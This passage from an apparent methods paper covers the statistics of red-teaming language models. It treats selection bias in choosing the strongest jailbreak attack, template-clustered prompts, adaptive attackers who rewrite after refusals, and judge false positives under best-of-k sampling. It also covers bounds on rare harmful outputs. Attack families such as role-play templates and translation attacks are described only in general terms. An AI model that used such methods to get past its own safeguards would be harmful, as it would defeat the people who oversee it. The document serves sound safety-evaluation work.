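Splitting the prompts makes the choice of attack less reliable because it is based on fewer prompts. Suppose one attack has a true rate of 15% and 49 others have 10%. If the tester chooses using 100 of 200 prompts, they pick the strongest attack only a little over a quarter of the time, so the chosen attack's rate on the other 100 averages about 11%. The highest rate on all 200 prompts would average about 16%, much closer to the 15% that matters to a defender. Splitting is therefore right for estimating how well the chosen attack works, but it can badly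 understate the highest true rate.

In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeat the split many times and average the results, so the outcome depends less on any one split. They developed the method for prompts and programs that a developer tunes for performance, and they use a bootstrap over test items to get intervals that hold jointly for several tuning budgets. Instead of picking a single winner, the method gives each candidate a weight that rises with its score on the first part of the data. In their main experiments, a candidate that scores 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1 gets only about 5% more weight than one that scores 0.10. With that setting, the result would be close to the average over all attacks, so a safety tester would need to put much more weight on the highest-scoring attacks.

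Xu and colleagues correct the winner's score without setting any tasks aside. They draw random subsets of the benchmark with replacement, with 268 tasks in each for SWE-bench Verified. For each subset, they find the winner and record how far its score on the subset exceeds its score on all 500 tasks. They then average these excesses and scale the average down to allow for the smaller subsets, which gives the correction. Bickel and colleagues proposed this remedy for extremes, and Xu and colleagues apply it to averages.

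To test the correction, they chose winners on half of each benchmark and rescored them on the other half, repeating this for 200 random splits per benchmark. The winners' scores were off by 2.38 points on average before the correction and 0.73 after it. In a simulation with known true scores, the correction reduced the average overstatement from 1.41 points to 0.21, but the typical error fell only from 1.97 to 1.55, because the correction removes bias and leaves most of the noise. The theory behind it assumes that models are either exactly tied or separated by a clear gap, and it may overcorrect when the true differences are about as large as the noise. The correction is a good way to improve an estimate, but a tester who needs a guarantee should use a union bound or fresh prompts.

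A tester can also avoid the selection problem by reporting the share of prompts on which at least one attack succeeds. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that a defender should also know how many prompts are vulnerable to at least one variant of an attack. In its experiments with two families of attacks, the best single variant failed on some prompts where other variants succeeded. The share of prompts on which at least one attack succeeds is an average of maxima, like a best-of-k rate, so McDiarmid's margin is centered on the true value of that share. But this share describes an attacker who tries every attack, while the highest true rate describes one who has to settle on a single attack. If 50 attacks succeed independently on 10% of prompts each, at least one succeeds on 99.5% of prompts, even though the highest true rate is 10%.

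### The objection that overstating risk is harmless

A safety tester who would rather overstate a risk than understate it can reasonably accept the bias when making a single decision about one model, such as whether its highest rate is below a fixed limit. The bias becomes a problem when comparing two numbers with different biases.

Suppose two models each have a true rate of 10% for every attack. One developer tries 5 attacks and the other tries 50, each on 200 prompts. Their highest observed rates average 12.5% and 15.1%, so the more thoroughly tested model looks less safe, and a developer could improve its published figure by testing less. Trying more attacks may also raise the maximum by finding a stronger one, but readers can't tell from the published maximum whether that happened or the increase was due to chance. Maxima over 5 and 50 attacks don't meet Chouldechova and colleagues'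 condition that the targets be comparable.

Using the same number of attacks doesn't fully solve the problem, because the bias also depends on how many attacks have true rates close to the highest. If one attack has a true rate of 15% on a model and the other 49 have 1%, the highest observed rate averages 15%. It averages almost the same on a model where all 50 attacks have a true rate of 10%, so the bias hides a real difference of 5 points.

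An overstated risk can also make a useless safeguard look effective later. A developer might find that the strongest of 50 attacks succeeds 15% of the time, add a safeguard, and measure that attack again on fresh prompts. If every attack's true rate is 10% and the safeguard does nothing, the second measurement will average 10%, and the safeguard will seem to have cut the attack's success rate by a third. The developer can avoid this error by measuring the chosen attack on fresh prompts both with and without the safeguard.

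These corrections address only errors that more prompts would also reduce. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* tested eight attacks on three models, and the attack with the highest average rate under one judging procedure (52.7%) had a rate of only 6.7% under another. This 46-point gap is far larger than the selection bias in any example above.

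## Dependent attempts and judge errors

The margins so far assume that the inputs are independent and that the judge's verdicts are correct. Real test runs often break both assumptions. Dependence can make a margin too narrow, and judge errors can center it on the wrong value, especially when the statistic is a maximum.

### Prompts from shared templates

Testers often build prompts from templates, such as a role-play script with a gap for the harmful request. If a script gets past a model's safeguards with one request, it will probably do so with others. Suppose a tester writes 400 prompts, 20 from each of 20 templates. If the target is the success rate on these 20 templates, the 6.8-point margin can still hold, because McDiarmid's inequality allows some prompts to be more likely to succeed than others. But if the target is the success rate across all the templates an attacker might write,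 the sample has only 20 independent draws, one per template.

In the extreme case, all the prompts from a template get the same verdict, so the 400 verdicts carry no more information than 20. If half of all possible templates work, the observed rate differs from the true 50% by more than the 95% margin of 6.8 points in about half of test runs, when it should do so in at most 5%.

Most cases are less extreme. Let m be the number of prompts per template and ρ the correlation between the verdicts on two prompts from the same template. Clustering multiplies the variance of the average by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The effective sample size is the number of prompts divided by the design effect.

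| Correlation within a template | Design effect | Effective sample size of 400 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 400 |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 138 |
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 38 |
| 0.9 | 18.1 | 22 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 |

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, warns against using the effective sample size in an exact binomial interval, because that size is an approximation for variances and not a count of trials. A tester who wants a guarantee can treat each template's 20 prompts as a single input to McDiarmid's inequality, which gives a margin of 30 points.

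Clustering also weakens the evidence from a test with no successes. If the true success rate is 1%, the chance that all 400 prompts fail is 1.8% when they are independent and 82% when each template's prompts share one verdict.

The usual advice for evaluations is to compute clustered standard errors. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) multiplies the deviations from the overall average for each pair of prompts in the same cluster. Twice the sum of these products, divided by the square of the number of prompts, is then added to the ordinary squared standard error of the average. If prompts in a cluster tend to succeed or fail together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. On three benchmarks, the clustered standard errors were 1.1, 1.9 and 3.05 times the ordinary ones. The largest ratio, which corresponds to a design effect of about nine, came from a reading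 test with several questions on each passage.

Clustered standard errors are unreliable when there are few clusters. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites econometric work that recommends at least about 50 clusters, and warns that with 11 to 20 a nominal 5% test gives false alarms 8% to 12% of the time. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, partly corrects for this. According to the institute's *Scoring Metrics*, Inspect's intervals use a t distribution based on the number of clusters, which raises the usual multiplier from 1.96 to 2.09 when the clusters are 20 templates. Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered intervals based on the central limit theorem fail on small evaluations, and proposed a Bayesian model in which each cluster has its own success rate.

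Readers can rarely make these adjustments themselves. Kaur reviewed nine public safety disclosures for frontier models and found that none reported how strongly results within a cluster were correlated.

### Attempts that return the same response

Repeated attempts at one prompt also form a cluster. If a tester makes 10 attempts at each of 400 prompts, the 4,000 verdicts are not independent draws from the population of prompts. Miller recommends averaging the attempts at each prompt first and computing the standard error from the 400 averages. If the prompts' success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a second attempt per prompt cuts the variance of the overall average by a third. No number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of prompts.

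NIST demonstrates statistical models that separate variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to the same question. It examined two reasoning tasks on which a set of AI models averaged roughly 83%. On one task, scores varied more between questions, so the main way to improve the estimate is to add questions. On the other, scores varied more between repeated answers, so extra attempts are more useful there.

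These calculations assume that each attempt is an independent random draw from the model. If the test software reuses stored responses or restarts the random number generator from the same seed, 1,000 attempts may all return the same response. If that response is a failure, the 95% upper limit on the prompt's success probability is 95%, rather than the 0.3% that 1,000 independent failures would give. The grouped margin for a best-of-k rate remains valid, but the expected value at its center is now the single-attempt rate.

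Setting the model's temperature (the randomness of its word choice) to zero also makes attempts identical, and it changes what the test measures. A harmful response with a 1% chance of appearing at the normal setting may never appear at temperature zero, however many attempts the tester makes. Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero just to reduce noise.

### Attacks that worked on other models

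Gray Swan's benchmark replays attacks that had already worked against several other models. If each attack only has to pass a fixed threshold, such as success against three models, the selected attacks are independent as long as the original ones were. If the organizers instead keep the best 50 attacks per scenario, whether an attack is selected depends on the others' results. Attacks that exploit the same weakness are also likely to succeed or fail together on a new model.

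Selecting which attacks to include changes what a benchmark measures, even if the attacks are independent. Suppose one attack in ten exploits a weakness common to many models and works on the new model 20% of the time, while the others never work on it. The average success rate over all attacks is 2%, but a benchmark that keeps only the first kind will give a rate of about 20%. That overstates the threat from a typical attack, but it could still understate the threat from someone who develops attacks against the new model directly. A margin calculated from the replayed attacks doesn't cover either difference.

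### Attackers who adapt to refusals

An attacker who rewrites each prompt after seeing the last refusal makes every attempt depend on earlier ones. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality still gives a margin. Let p_j be the probability that attempt j succeeds, given everything that happened before it. Then for n attempts,

P(|observed success rate − (p_1 + … + p_n)/n| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²).

The proof is the same as McDiarmid's, except that the difference between each verdict and p_j replaces the forecast revision. Given the earlier attempts, this difference has an expected value of zero and lies between −p_j and 1 − p_j, an interval of length 1. McDiarmid's proof needs independence to keep such intervals short, but here they are short because each verdict is 0 or 1. With 400 adaptive attempts, the observed rate is therefore within 6.8 points of the average p_j with 95% probability, the same margin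 as for independent attempts.

However, the average p_j can differ from run to run. Suppose the first attempt has a 50% chance of success. If it succeeds, the attacker has found a weakness and each later attempt succeeds with probability 0.6. If it fails, no later attempt succeeds. The observed success rate over 400 attempts will be either about 60% or exactly 0%. Each result is close to the average p_j for its run but far from the expected value of 30%.

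The inequality doesn't limit what a different attacker would achieve, because the p_j are the success probabilities of the prompts that this attacker chose. An unskilled attacker may try 400 prompts that had almost no chance of working, and the results will correctly show a rate near zero. A more skilled attacker would choose other prompts that the test never sampled. If no possible prompt had a success probability above p, even an adaptive attacker would succeed within k attempts with probability at most 1 − (1 − p)^k, but one attacker's results can't establish such a ceiling.

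A tester needs several attackers to draw conclusions about others. Kaur counts an adaptive campaign as one trial, however many attempts it contains, and requires a repeat to start from scratch with a different operator or random seed. With ten independent campaigns, McDiarmid's margin for the share that succeed is 43 points. A failed campaign is also weak evidence of safety unless the same procedure usually succeeds on unsafe models and fails on safe ones. In Kaur's illustration, if a procedure succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, a failure cuts the odds that a model is unsafe to one ninth of their previous value. If the procedure succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, a failure cuts the odds only to two thirds.

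### McDiarmid-type bounds for dependent data

Other theorems keep the margin around the fixed expected value and widen it to allow for dependence. They require a limit on how strongly one input can influence later ones. Many earlier versions summarize this influence in a single number, such as the rate at which the effect of an early input fades. Li (2026), in *Matrix-Decoupled Concentration for Autoregressive Sequences*, tracks the influence between each pair of inputs. The method is intended for tokens, the word fragments that a language model generates one after another.

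Let H(i, j) be the most that changing input i alone can alter the probability of any event involving a later input j, when all the other inputs before j stay the same. The matrix H contains these direct influences, and Γ = I + H + H² + … adds the indirect ones that pass through intermediate inputs. If c is the list of sensitivities, then

P(|f − E f| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2t² / ((Γc)_1² + … + (Γc)_n²)).

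For independent inputs, H is zero and this bound is McDiarmid's inequality. If each attempt depends only on the previous one, and the previous one can shift its success probability by at most 0.5, the margin for 400 attempts at most doubles, to 13.6 points. For the attacker whose first attempt decides all the others, the margin is 82 points. That is close to useless, but any valid margin for this attacker has to include both 0% and 60%.

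The entries of Γc are never smaller than those of c, so if the margin for a maximum is already wider than the scale, allowing for dependence can't narrow it. Allowing for dependence also requires knowing the largest influence each attempt could have on later ones after every possible history, which a tester can't determine from a list of verdicts.

Li proves that for a score based only on the last token, the bound doesn't grow with the length of the response if the direct influences on any one token add up to less than 1. Li argues that this condition fits models in which each token depends on a limited window of earlier ones. But a limited window only guarantees that the total is finite. Three earlier tokens with an influence of 0.4 each already add up to 1.2. Even if the condition holds, the two-sided 95% margin for a single score between 0 and 1 is at least 1.36, which is wider than the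 score's whole range, so the result gives no useful guarantee about the safety score of one response.

### How maxima magnify judge errors

Suppose a model never gives a harmful response, but the judge wrongly flags 0.5% of its responses as harmful. If these errors are independent, the chance that the judge flags at least one of 100 attempts is 1 − 0.995^100, or 39%.

| Attempts per prompt | Average success rate reported | Best-of-k success rate reported |
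|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 99.3% |

The true rate is zero in every cell. With 200 prompts, McDiarmid's margin around the 39% is 9.6 points, and repeating the test would probably give a similar result, so neither would show that the 39% is wrong. The sample maximum is even less reliable, because a single false flag among the 20,000 responses determines it.

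The 39% depends on how the errors are spread across prompts. If the judge always misreads responses to 0.5% of prompts and never errs on the rest, the best-of-100 rate is 0.5%. If no prompt gets more than one false flag, the rate is 50%. A tester who knows only the judge's average error rate therefore can't work out how much to subtract.

An average success rate is easier to correct for judge errors. Nguyen and colleagues note that the reported rate equals the true rate times the share of real successes that the judge detects, plus the share of unsuccessful responses times the judge's false-positive rate. A tester who knows the judge's detection and false-positive rates on the test responses can solve this equation for the true rate.

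An error rate of 0.5% is optimistic for ambiguous responses. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges with human labels on two datasets. The most accurate judge, JADES, had a false-positive rate of 5.8% on the first dataset and 3.9% on the second. The second dataset contains no outright refusals, which are usually easier to judge. The published rates for JADES imply 10 false flags among the 257 unsuccessful responses in that dataset. A judge from JailbreakBench was wrong on about 30 of the 85 responses it flagged there. If one attempt in ten avoids a refusal and JADES wrongly flags 3.9% of those, it would report at least one success in 100 attempts on 32% of prompts where no attempt succeeded.

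Checking a judge well enough for best-of-k testing takes a large sample. To show with 95% confidence that its false-positive rate is below 0.5%, a tester needs about 600 harmless responses with no false flags. If errors are independent, the rate must be about 0.05% or lower to keep the share of prompts with a false success within 100 attempts below 5%. Showing that with the same confidence takes about 5,800 harmless responses with no false flags.

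### Three judges and 100 attempts

The October 2026 study by Nguyen and colleagues shows how much scores can depend on the judge. They ran the eight attacks on Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B with the same 50 harmful requests and scored the responses with three judges. Keyword matching counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. A fine-tuned classifier gives each response a risk score. The language model Qwen3-30B checks whether the response refuses and rates how specific and convincing it is.

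Attacks that translate the request into a less common language had an average success rate of 96.0% when judged by keyword matching, 62.7% by the classifier and 2.7% by Qwen3-30B. They ranked first of the eight attacks under the first two judges and last under the third. In 31 of 50 final responses, Vicuna had only translated the request back into English. These responses contain no refusal phrase, but they don't help an attacker.

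In a separate experiment, they sent each request to Llama 2 unchanged, 100 times. With one attempt per request, all three judges reported a success rate of 0%. With 100 attempts, the rate was 100% according to keyword matching, 80% according to the classifier and 50% according to Qwen3-30B. An informal manual review put it at about 42%, so repetition probably exposed real failures as well as judge errors. If 42% is correct and Qwen3-30B missed no real failures, a false-positive rate of only 0.15% per response would explain the eight-point difference.

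The exact figures are uncertain because the manual review had no formal criteria and the paper doesn't fully specify which responses each judge saw. Qwen3-30B also helped generate or select prompts for two of the attacks, including the one it ranked highest. An attack that searches for a judge's approval may find responses that the judge misclassifies, so an error rate measured on ordinary responses may understate the judge's error rate on that attack. Fixing the judge alone would not make the study's rankings comparable, since two of the attacks swapped ranks when their attempt budgets changed.

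### Re-judging apparent successes

A tester can have a second judge check every response that the first one flags. If the second judge confirms 5% of the first judge's false flags, the combined false-positive rate falls from 0.5% to 0.025%, and the false best-of-100 rate falls from 39% to 2.5%.

Running the same judge again helps much less. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, collected ten verdicts per item from each of seven language models. On the main dataset, the correlation between repeated verdicts was 0.50 to 0.93, so ten verdicts provided only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. If a safety judge's false flags are as strongly correlated, a second run confirms 50% to 93% of them, and the false best-of-100 rate falls only to 22% to 37%. The models in the study checked answers against a reference,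 so the correlation for judgments of harm may differ. A different judge or a person is still the safer choice for the second check.

The second check has to cover every flagged response. Suppose each attempt has a 0.5% chance of real success and about the same chance of a false flag. The true rate of at least one success in 100 attempts is 39%. If the tester stops at the first flagged response and discards the prompt if that flag is false, the reported rate is only 32%, because some discarded prompts would have produced a real success later.

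Re-judging also can't recover successes that the first judge missed, and it adds the second judge's misses. In the second dataset, Mu's figures imply that JADES missed 6 of 73 real successes, or 8%. If two judges each miss 8% independently, counting only the successes they agree on would miss 15%. The effect on a best-of-k rate is smaller when a prompt has several successes, since the judges need to agree on only one. But if a judge can't recognize harmful content in a language, extra attempts in that language won't help.

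Finding successes that the judge missed requires checking some responses it did not flag. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends validating automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample, though it excludes adversarial safety testing from its scope. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reviewing the cases where judges disagree and a representative sample of all responses.

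A random sample can reveal a judge that misses many successes, but it can't easily rule out rare misses. Suppose a tester has 20,000 responses from 200 prompts, almost all unflagged, and human reviewers find no harmful content in a random sample of 600 unflagged responses. The 95% upper limit on the share of unflagged responses that are missed successes is 0.5%, or about 100 responses. If each came from a different prompt, half of the prompts could have a success that the judge missed.

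## What a finite sample can say about the true worst case

Even with a perfect judge and independent draws, a test can miss a model's worst possible response. The sample maximum is always a lower bound on the true worst case, but without further assumptions, no method can give a useful upper bound, however large the sample.

### Two models with the same test results

Suppose model A never scores above 0.2, and model B is identical except that each response has a 1-in-10,000 chance of scoring 1. Their true worst cases are 0.2 and 1. If a tester draws 1,000 responses from B, there is about a 90% chance (0.9999^1000) that none is a rare failure, in which case the scores look exactly like scores from A.

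Any method that computes an upper limit from the sample and is valid at the 95% level for every population can give model B a limit below 1 in at most 5% of tests. Let u be the chance that the limit falls below 1 for model A. Since B's samples are indistinguishable from A's 90% of the time, B's limit falls below 1 with probability at least 0.90u. So u can be at most about 5.5%, and making B's failures rarer brings that maximum down to 5%. The method must therefore return a limit of 1 for A, the harmless model, in at least 95% of tests. A tester could do equally well by ignoring the data and announcing a limit of 1 in 95% of tests and 0 in the rest. A larger sample doesn't help, because the same argument works with a rarer failure.

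Many other statistical targets are one-sided in this way. Donoho (1988), in *One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density*, gives the example of the number of peaks in a distribution. Data can show with 95% confidence that there are at least three peaks, but not that there are at most three, because a fourth could be too small to show up in the sample.

The average doesn't have this problem on a 0-to-1 scale, because giving a share p of the population a score of 1 raises the average by at most p. It would have it on a scale with no upper limit. *Bi-log-concave distribution functions* cites a 1956 result by Bahadur and Savage that rules out informative confidence regions for the mean of an arbitrary distribution.

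For language models, the true worst case over all responses may not distinguish one model from another. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* that the probability of a harmful response to a given prompt is rarely exactly zero, because the model picks each token at random. If every model has some tiny chance of a fully harmful response, every true worst case is 1, and the useful measure is how rare such responses are.

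Nazeri and colleagues can put a guaranteed lower limit on that probability. Their algorithm searches the tree of possible responses for harmful ones and adds up the probabilities the model assigns to them. The branches it hasn't explored can only increase the total. For an upper limit, they use random sampling and the exact binomial interval, which holds only at a chosen confidence level.

### How much of the population lies above the sample maximum

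A sample can limit how common worse responses are. Suppose more than a share ε of the population scores above the sample maximum. Then all n draws must have missed the highest-scoring share ε, which happens with probability at most (1 − ε)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives

ε = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because ln 20 is almost exactly 3. With 95% confidence, then, at most about 3/n of the population scores above the sample maximum. This holds for every distribution, with or without ties. If the worst of 1,000 responses scored 0.35, at most 0.3% of all responses score above 0.35, though they could score anything up to 1.

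The same equation gives the sample size for a chosen share:

| Largest share allowed above the sample maximum | Draws needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million |

*Nonparametric Tolerance Limits* tabulates such sample sizes and credits the general procedure to the statistician Samuel Wilks. Kirkpatrick, a statistician at the manufacturer Bendix, provided tables for using the m-th largest score as the limit instead of the maximum. With the second largest, the 1% guarantee takes 473 draws rather than 299. The extra draws may be worthwhile if the judge sometimes errs, because one false score of 1 makes a limit based on the maximum useless, but not one based on the second largest. The tester has to choose which score to use before seeing the results.

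### Later scores that beat the maximum

Suppose a tester draws n scores and users later draw m more from the same population. If ties are impossible, exactly one of the n + m scores is the highest, and each is equally likely to be the one. The chance that it comes from the later draws is therefore

m/(n + m).

For 1,000 tests and a million uses, this is 99.9%. With as many tests as uses, it is 50%, and reducing it to 5% takes 19 tests per use.

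When ties are possible, m/(n + m) is an upper limit on the chance that a later score is strictly higher. With 0-or-1 verdicts, the actual chance can come close to this limit. If each response is harmful with probability 0.0000069, a test of 1,000 responses finds no harmful ones 99.3% of the time, but a million uses produce at least one harmful response 99.9% of the time.

The formula gives the chance before the tester has seen any scores. If the test has already produced a score of 1, for example, no later score can beat it. The formula also doesn't show how far the maximum will rise. For 1,000 scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, a million further draws will almost certainly beat the maximum, but only by about 0.001. In the 0-or-1 example, any new maximum is a rise from 0 to 1.

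When m = 1, the chance that a single later score exceeds the test maximum is 1/(n + 1). After 1,000 tests, an average of 999 out of a million later scores would therefore be worse than every score in the test.

### Reading a clean test result

If all 1,000 verdicts are 0, the 3/n rule still allows for about 3,000 harmful responses in a million uses.

Kaur calculates how far a clean result should shift a tester's beliefs. Suppose the harm rate is either 1% or 0.5%. Seeing no harmful responses to 520 prompts, the size of the benchmark AdvBench, cuts the odds of the higher rate by a factor of about 14. If the rate is instead either 0.1% or 0.05%, the same result cuts the odds by a factor of only 1.3. A model with a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 would pass the 520-prompt test 95% of the time.

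In practice, many harmful requests do seem to have a small chance of getting a harmful response. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five models without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random attempts per request, it gave at least one harmful response to 74%. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Some of the increase may be judge error, because an automated judge scored the responses, and a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 would by itself flag at least one response as harmful on 63% of requests.

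All the guarantees so far are for the population that the tester sampled. Kaur shows that a clean test puts no limit on the harm rate in deployment unless something links the two populations. A kind of prompt that is very rare in the test could make up nearly all of the prompts that users send. A cap on such differences is enough to link them. If no kind of prompt is more than w times as common in deployment as in the test population, at most 3w/n of deployment scores exceed the sample maximum. For 1,000 tests and w = 10, that is 3%.

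The tester has to justify the value of w, which looks difficult for public benchmarks. Kaur compared the benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user requests and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real requests. But those requests came mostly from ordinary users, so the benchmarks could be much closer to what attackers send. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this.

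### Averaging the highest scores

Between the average and the maximum lie statistics that use only the worst part of the sample. Let T_j be the average of the j highest of n scores. Replacing one score changes the sum of the top j by at most 1, so the sensitivity of T_j is 1/j. The squared constants in McDiarmid's inequality add up to n/j², and the one-sided 95% margin is

√(n ln 20 / 2)/j ≈ 1.22√n/j.

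The margin is narrower than the scale only if j, the number of top scores averaged, exceeds 1.22√n. With 10,000 scores, McDiarmid's inequality therefore gives an informative bound only if the average covers at least the top 123.

The natural target for T_j is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average score in the worst share α = j/n of the population. Unlike the true worst case, the CVaR is stable when only a tiny share of the population changes. Giving a share p of the population a score of 1 raises the CVaR by at most p/α. A 1-in-10,000 failure can therefore move the average of the worst 1% by at most 0.01.

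The expected value of T_j is never above the CVaR. To see why, write the CVaR as the smallest value, over all thresholds w, of

w + E[max(X − w, 0)]/α,

where X is the score of one random response. T_j is the smallest value of the same expression with the sample average in place of the expected value. The expected value of a minimum is never more than the minimum of the expected values, so T_j tends to understate the CVaR. McDiarmid's margin therefore gives a valid lower limit on the CVaR, T_j minus the margin, but adding the margin to T_j doesn't guarantee an upper limit.

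When j is small, Talagrand's convex inequality gives a narrower margin than McDiarmid's, as it did for the highest category rate. Talagrand's inequality applies because T_j is the largest of all the averages of j scores, and its margin shrinks like 1/√j, regardless of n. With the version that Boucheron and colleagues prove, the margin for j = 100 is 0.24. But that margin limits how far T_j exceeds its expected value, and a safety tester is usually more worried about T_j being too low.

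Bounds designed for the CVaR cover that error directly. *Distribution oblivious, risk-aware algorithms for multi-armed bandits with unbounded rewards* (2019) proves one for scores in a bounded range. On a 0-to-1 scale it becomes

P(T_j ≤ CVaR − t) ≤ 3 exp(−4jt²/(9 + 3.2t)).

The bound depends on j but not on n, and its 95% margin is narrower than the scale once j reaches 13.

| Scores averaged, out of 10,000 | McDiarmid's margin around the expected value | CVaR bound's margin for understating the target | Smallest possible allowance if every score is 0 |
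|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 0.031 | 0.0003 |
| 1,000 | 0.12 | 0.098 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 1.2 (empty) | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 12 (empty) | 1.1 (empty) | 0.3 |

The last column comes from the same argument that rules out limits on the true worst case. If all 10,000 scores are 0, a valid 95% method can't exclude a population in which nearly 3 in 10,000 responses score 1. That population's CVaR is 3/j, so no distribution-free upper limit can be lower than that. For j of 3 or less, even the best possible method gives no useful bound.

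Reducing the margin for the worst 1% of the population to 0.1 takes about 1.5 million scores with McDiarmid's inequality but only about 95,000 with the CVaR bound.

Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019), in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk*, make more use of the observed scores. Pariente and Indelman (2025), in *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies*, restate the resulting upper limit in an easily interpreted form. With 10,000 scores, the observed share of responses below any given score is at most 1.2 percentage points too high, with 95% confidence. The tester therefore assumes that an unseen 1.2% of the population scores 1. The limit on the average score of the worst 10% is then 12% times 1 plus 88% times the average of roughly the top 878 observed scores. If all of those were 0.2, the limit would be 0.30. Once the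 share of interest is 1.2% or less, it consists entirely of the assumed scores of 1, so the limit is 1. This happens at j = 122, where McDiarmid's margin also becomes uninformative.

In their experiments, Thomas and Learned-Miller found this upper limit significantly tighter than Brown's earlier one in most cases, though Brown's can be tighter. Brown's margin also shrinks like 1/√j and is 0.45 for j = 100, so it still works at shares where the newer limit is uninformative. *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) adds a further refinement, replacing the width of the scale under the square root with the CVaR itself. If the worst 1% of responses average 0.04, this shrinks the main part of the margin to a fifth of its size.

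With 0-or-1 verdicts, the CVaR is the harm rate divided by α, capped at 1. A tester needs none of these bounds, because applying the same formula to the exact binomial limit on the harm rate gives a limit on the CVaR.

### Limits for percentiles

A tester may prefer to report a percentile, such as the score that 99% of responses don't exceed. McDiarmid's inequality gives no useful margin for a sample percentile, because changing one score can move it across the whole scale. If half of the scores are 0 and half are 1, changing one score can move the median from 0 to 1.

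Counting the scores that fall in the top 1% of the population avoids the problem. Each draw has a 1% chance of landing there, so the count in a sample of 1,000 is binomial with a mean of 10. There is a 97% chance that the count is at least five, in which case the fifth-largest score is at or above the 99th percentile. That score is therefore a valid 95% upper limit on the percentile. A two-sided 95% interval runs from the 18th-largest score to the fourth-largest. These intervals are valid for any distribution, though ties may make them cover the percentile more often than necessary.

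The interval's endpoints are fixed ranks, so its width in scores depends on the data. It is narrow if the 4th- and 18th-largest scores are close together, and it can cover most of the scale if they are far apart. For higher percentiles, the sample may be too small to supply an upper limit. The maximum of 1,000 scores is a 95% upper limit on the 99.7th percentile, by the 3/n rule. It reaches the 99.9th percentile only 63% of the time, so the only valid 95% upper limit for that percentile is the top of the scale.

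### Assumptions that would bound the worst case

To put an upper bound on the true worst case, the tester has to rule out populations like model B's. The most direct way is to assume that if scores above some level are possible at all, they make up at least a share p of the population. Then 3/p draws, or about 300 for p = 1%, are enough to find one with 95% probability. But Angell and colleagues found prompts for which a harmful response appeared only after 10,000 or more attempts, so for language models p would have to be very small. Assumptions about the shape of the upper tail are less strict, but they lead to forecasts rather than guarantees.

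The tester could also assume smoothness. *Optimal Confidence Bands for Shape-Restricted Curves* explains that there are usually no informative confidence bands for an arbitrary curve, so statisticians assume some degree of smoothness or restrict the curve's shape. For prompts, the smoothness assumption would be that the expected harm score changes by at most L for each unit of distance between two prompts. If every possible prompt is within distance r of a tested one, then no prompt's expected score can exceed the highest expected score among the tested prompts by more than L × r. The tester would also need enough attempts at each tested prompt to estimate its expected score.

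Covering a space takes an enormous number of tests unless the space has few dimensions. Suppose d numbers between 0 and 1 describe each prompt, the distance between two prompts is the largest difference in any of these numbers, and L = 1. A margin of 0.1 then requires a grid with five points along each dimension, or 5^d tests. That is about 10 million tests for d = 10 and 8 × 10^69 for d = 100, and language models represent prompts with thousands of numbers. With fewer than 5^d tests, some cell of the grid contains no tested prompt, and the score could rise by 0.1 there without the tester noticing.

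It is doubtful that harm scores are smooth at all. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. Some rewordings changed the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimate rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. The published examples show the most harmful of the 25 rewordings, so they exaggerate the effect of a typical one, and the smallest probabilities are rough estimates. A change from one in a billion to one in a thousand would be compatible with a small L, since it adds only 0.001 to the expected score, but a rise to 28% would not be if the two prompts count as close.

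Research on ordinary tasks suggests the same. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, traced prompts with the same meaning through the layers of small language models. In Llama3.2-3B, the distance between the prompts' internal representations grew from almost 0 to about 70. This makes the upper bound on how much the outputs can differ high, but doesn't show that they differ that much. When Liu and Chu forced the distance to zero at one layer, the outputs became less sensitive to wording. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, measured sensitivity in 50 open models and found that larger scale and supervised fine-tuning reduce it. That is encouraging for newer models, but a lower average sensitivity doesn't give a maximum for L.

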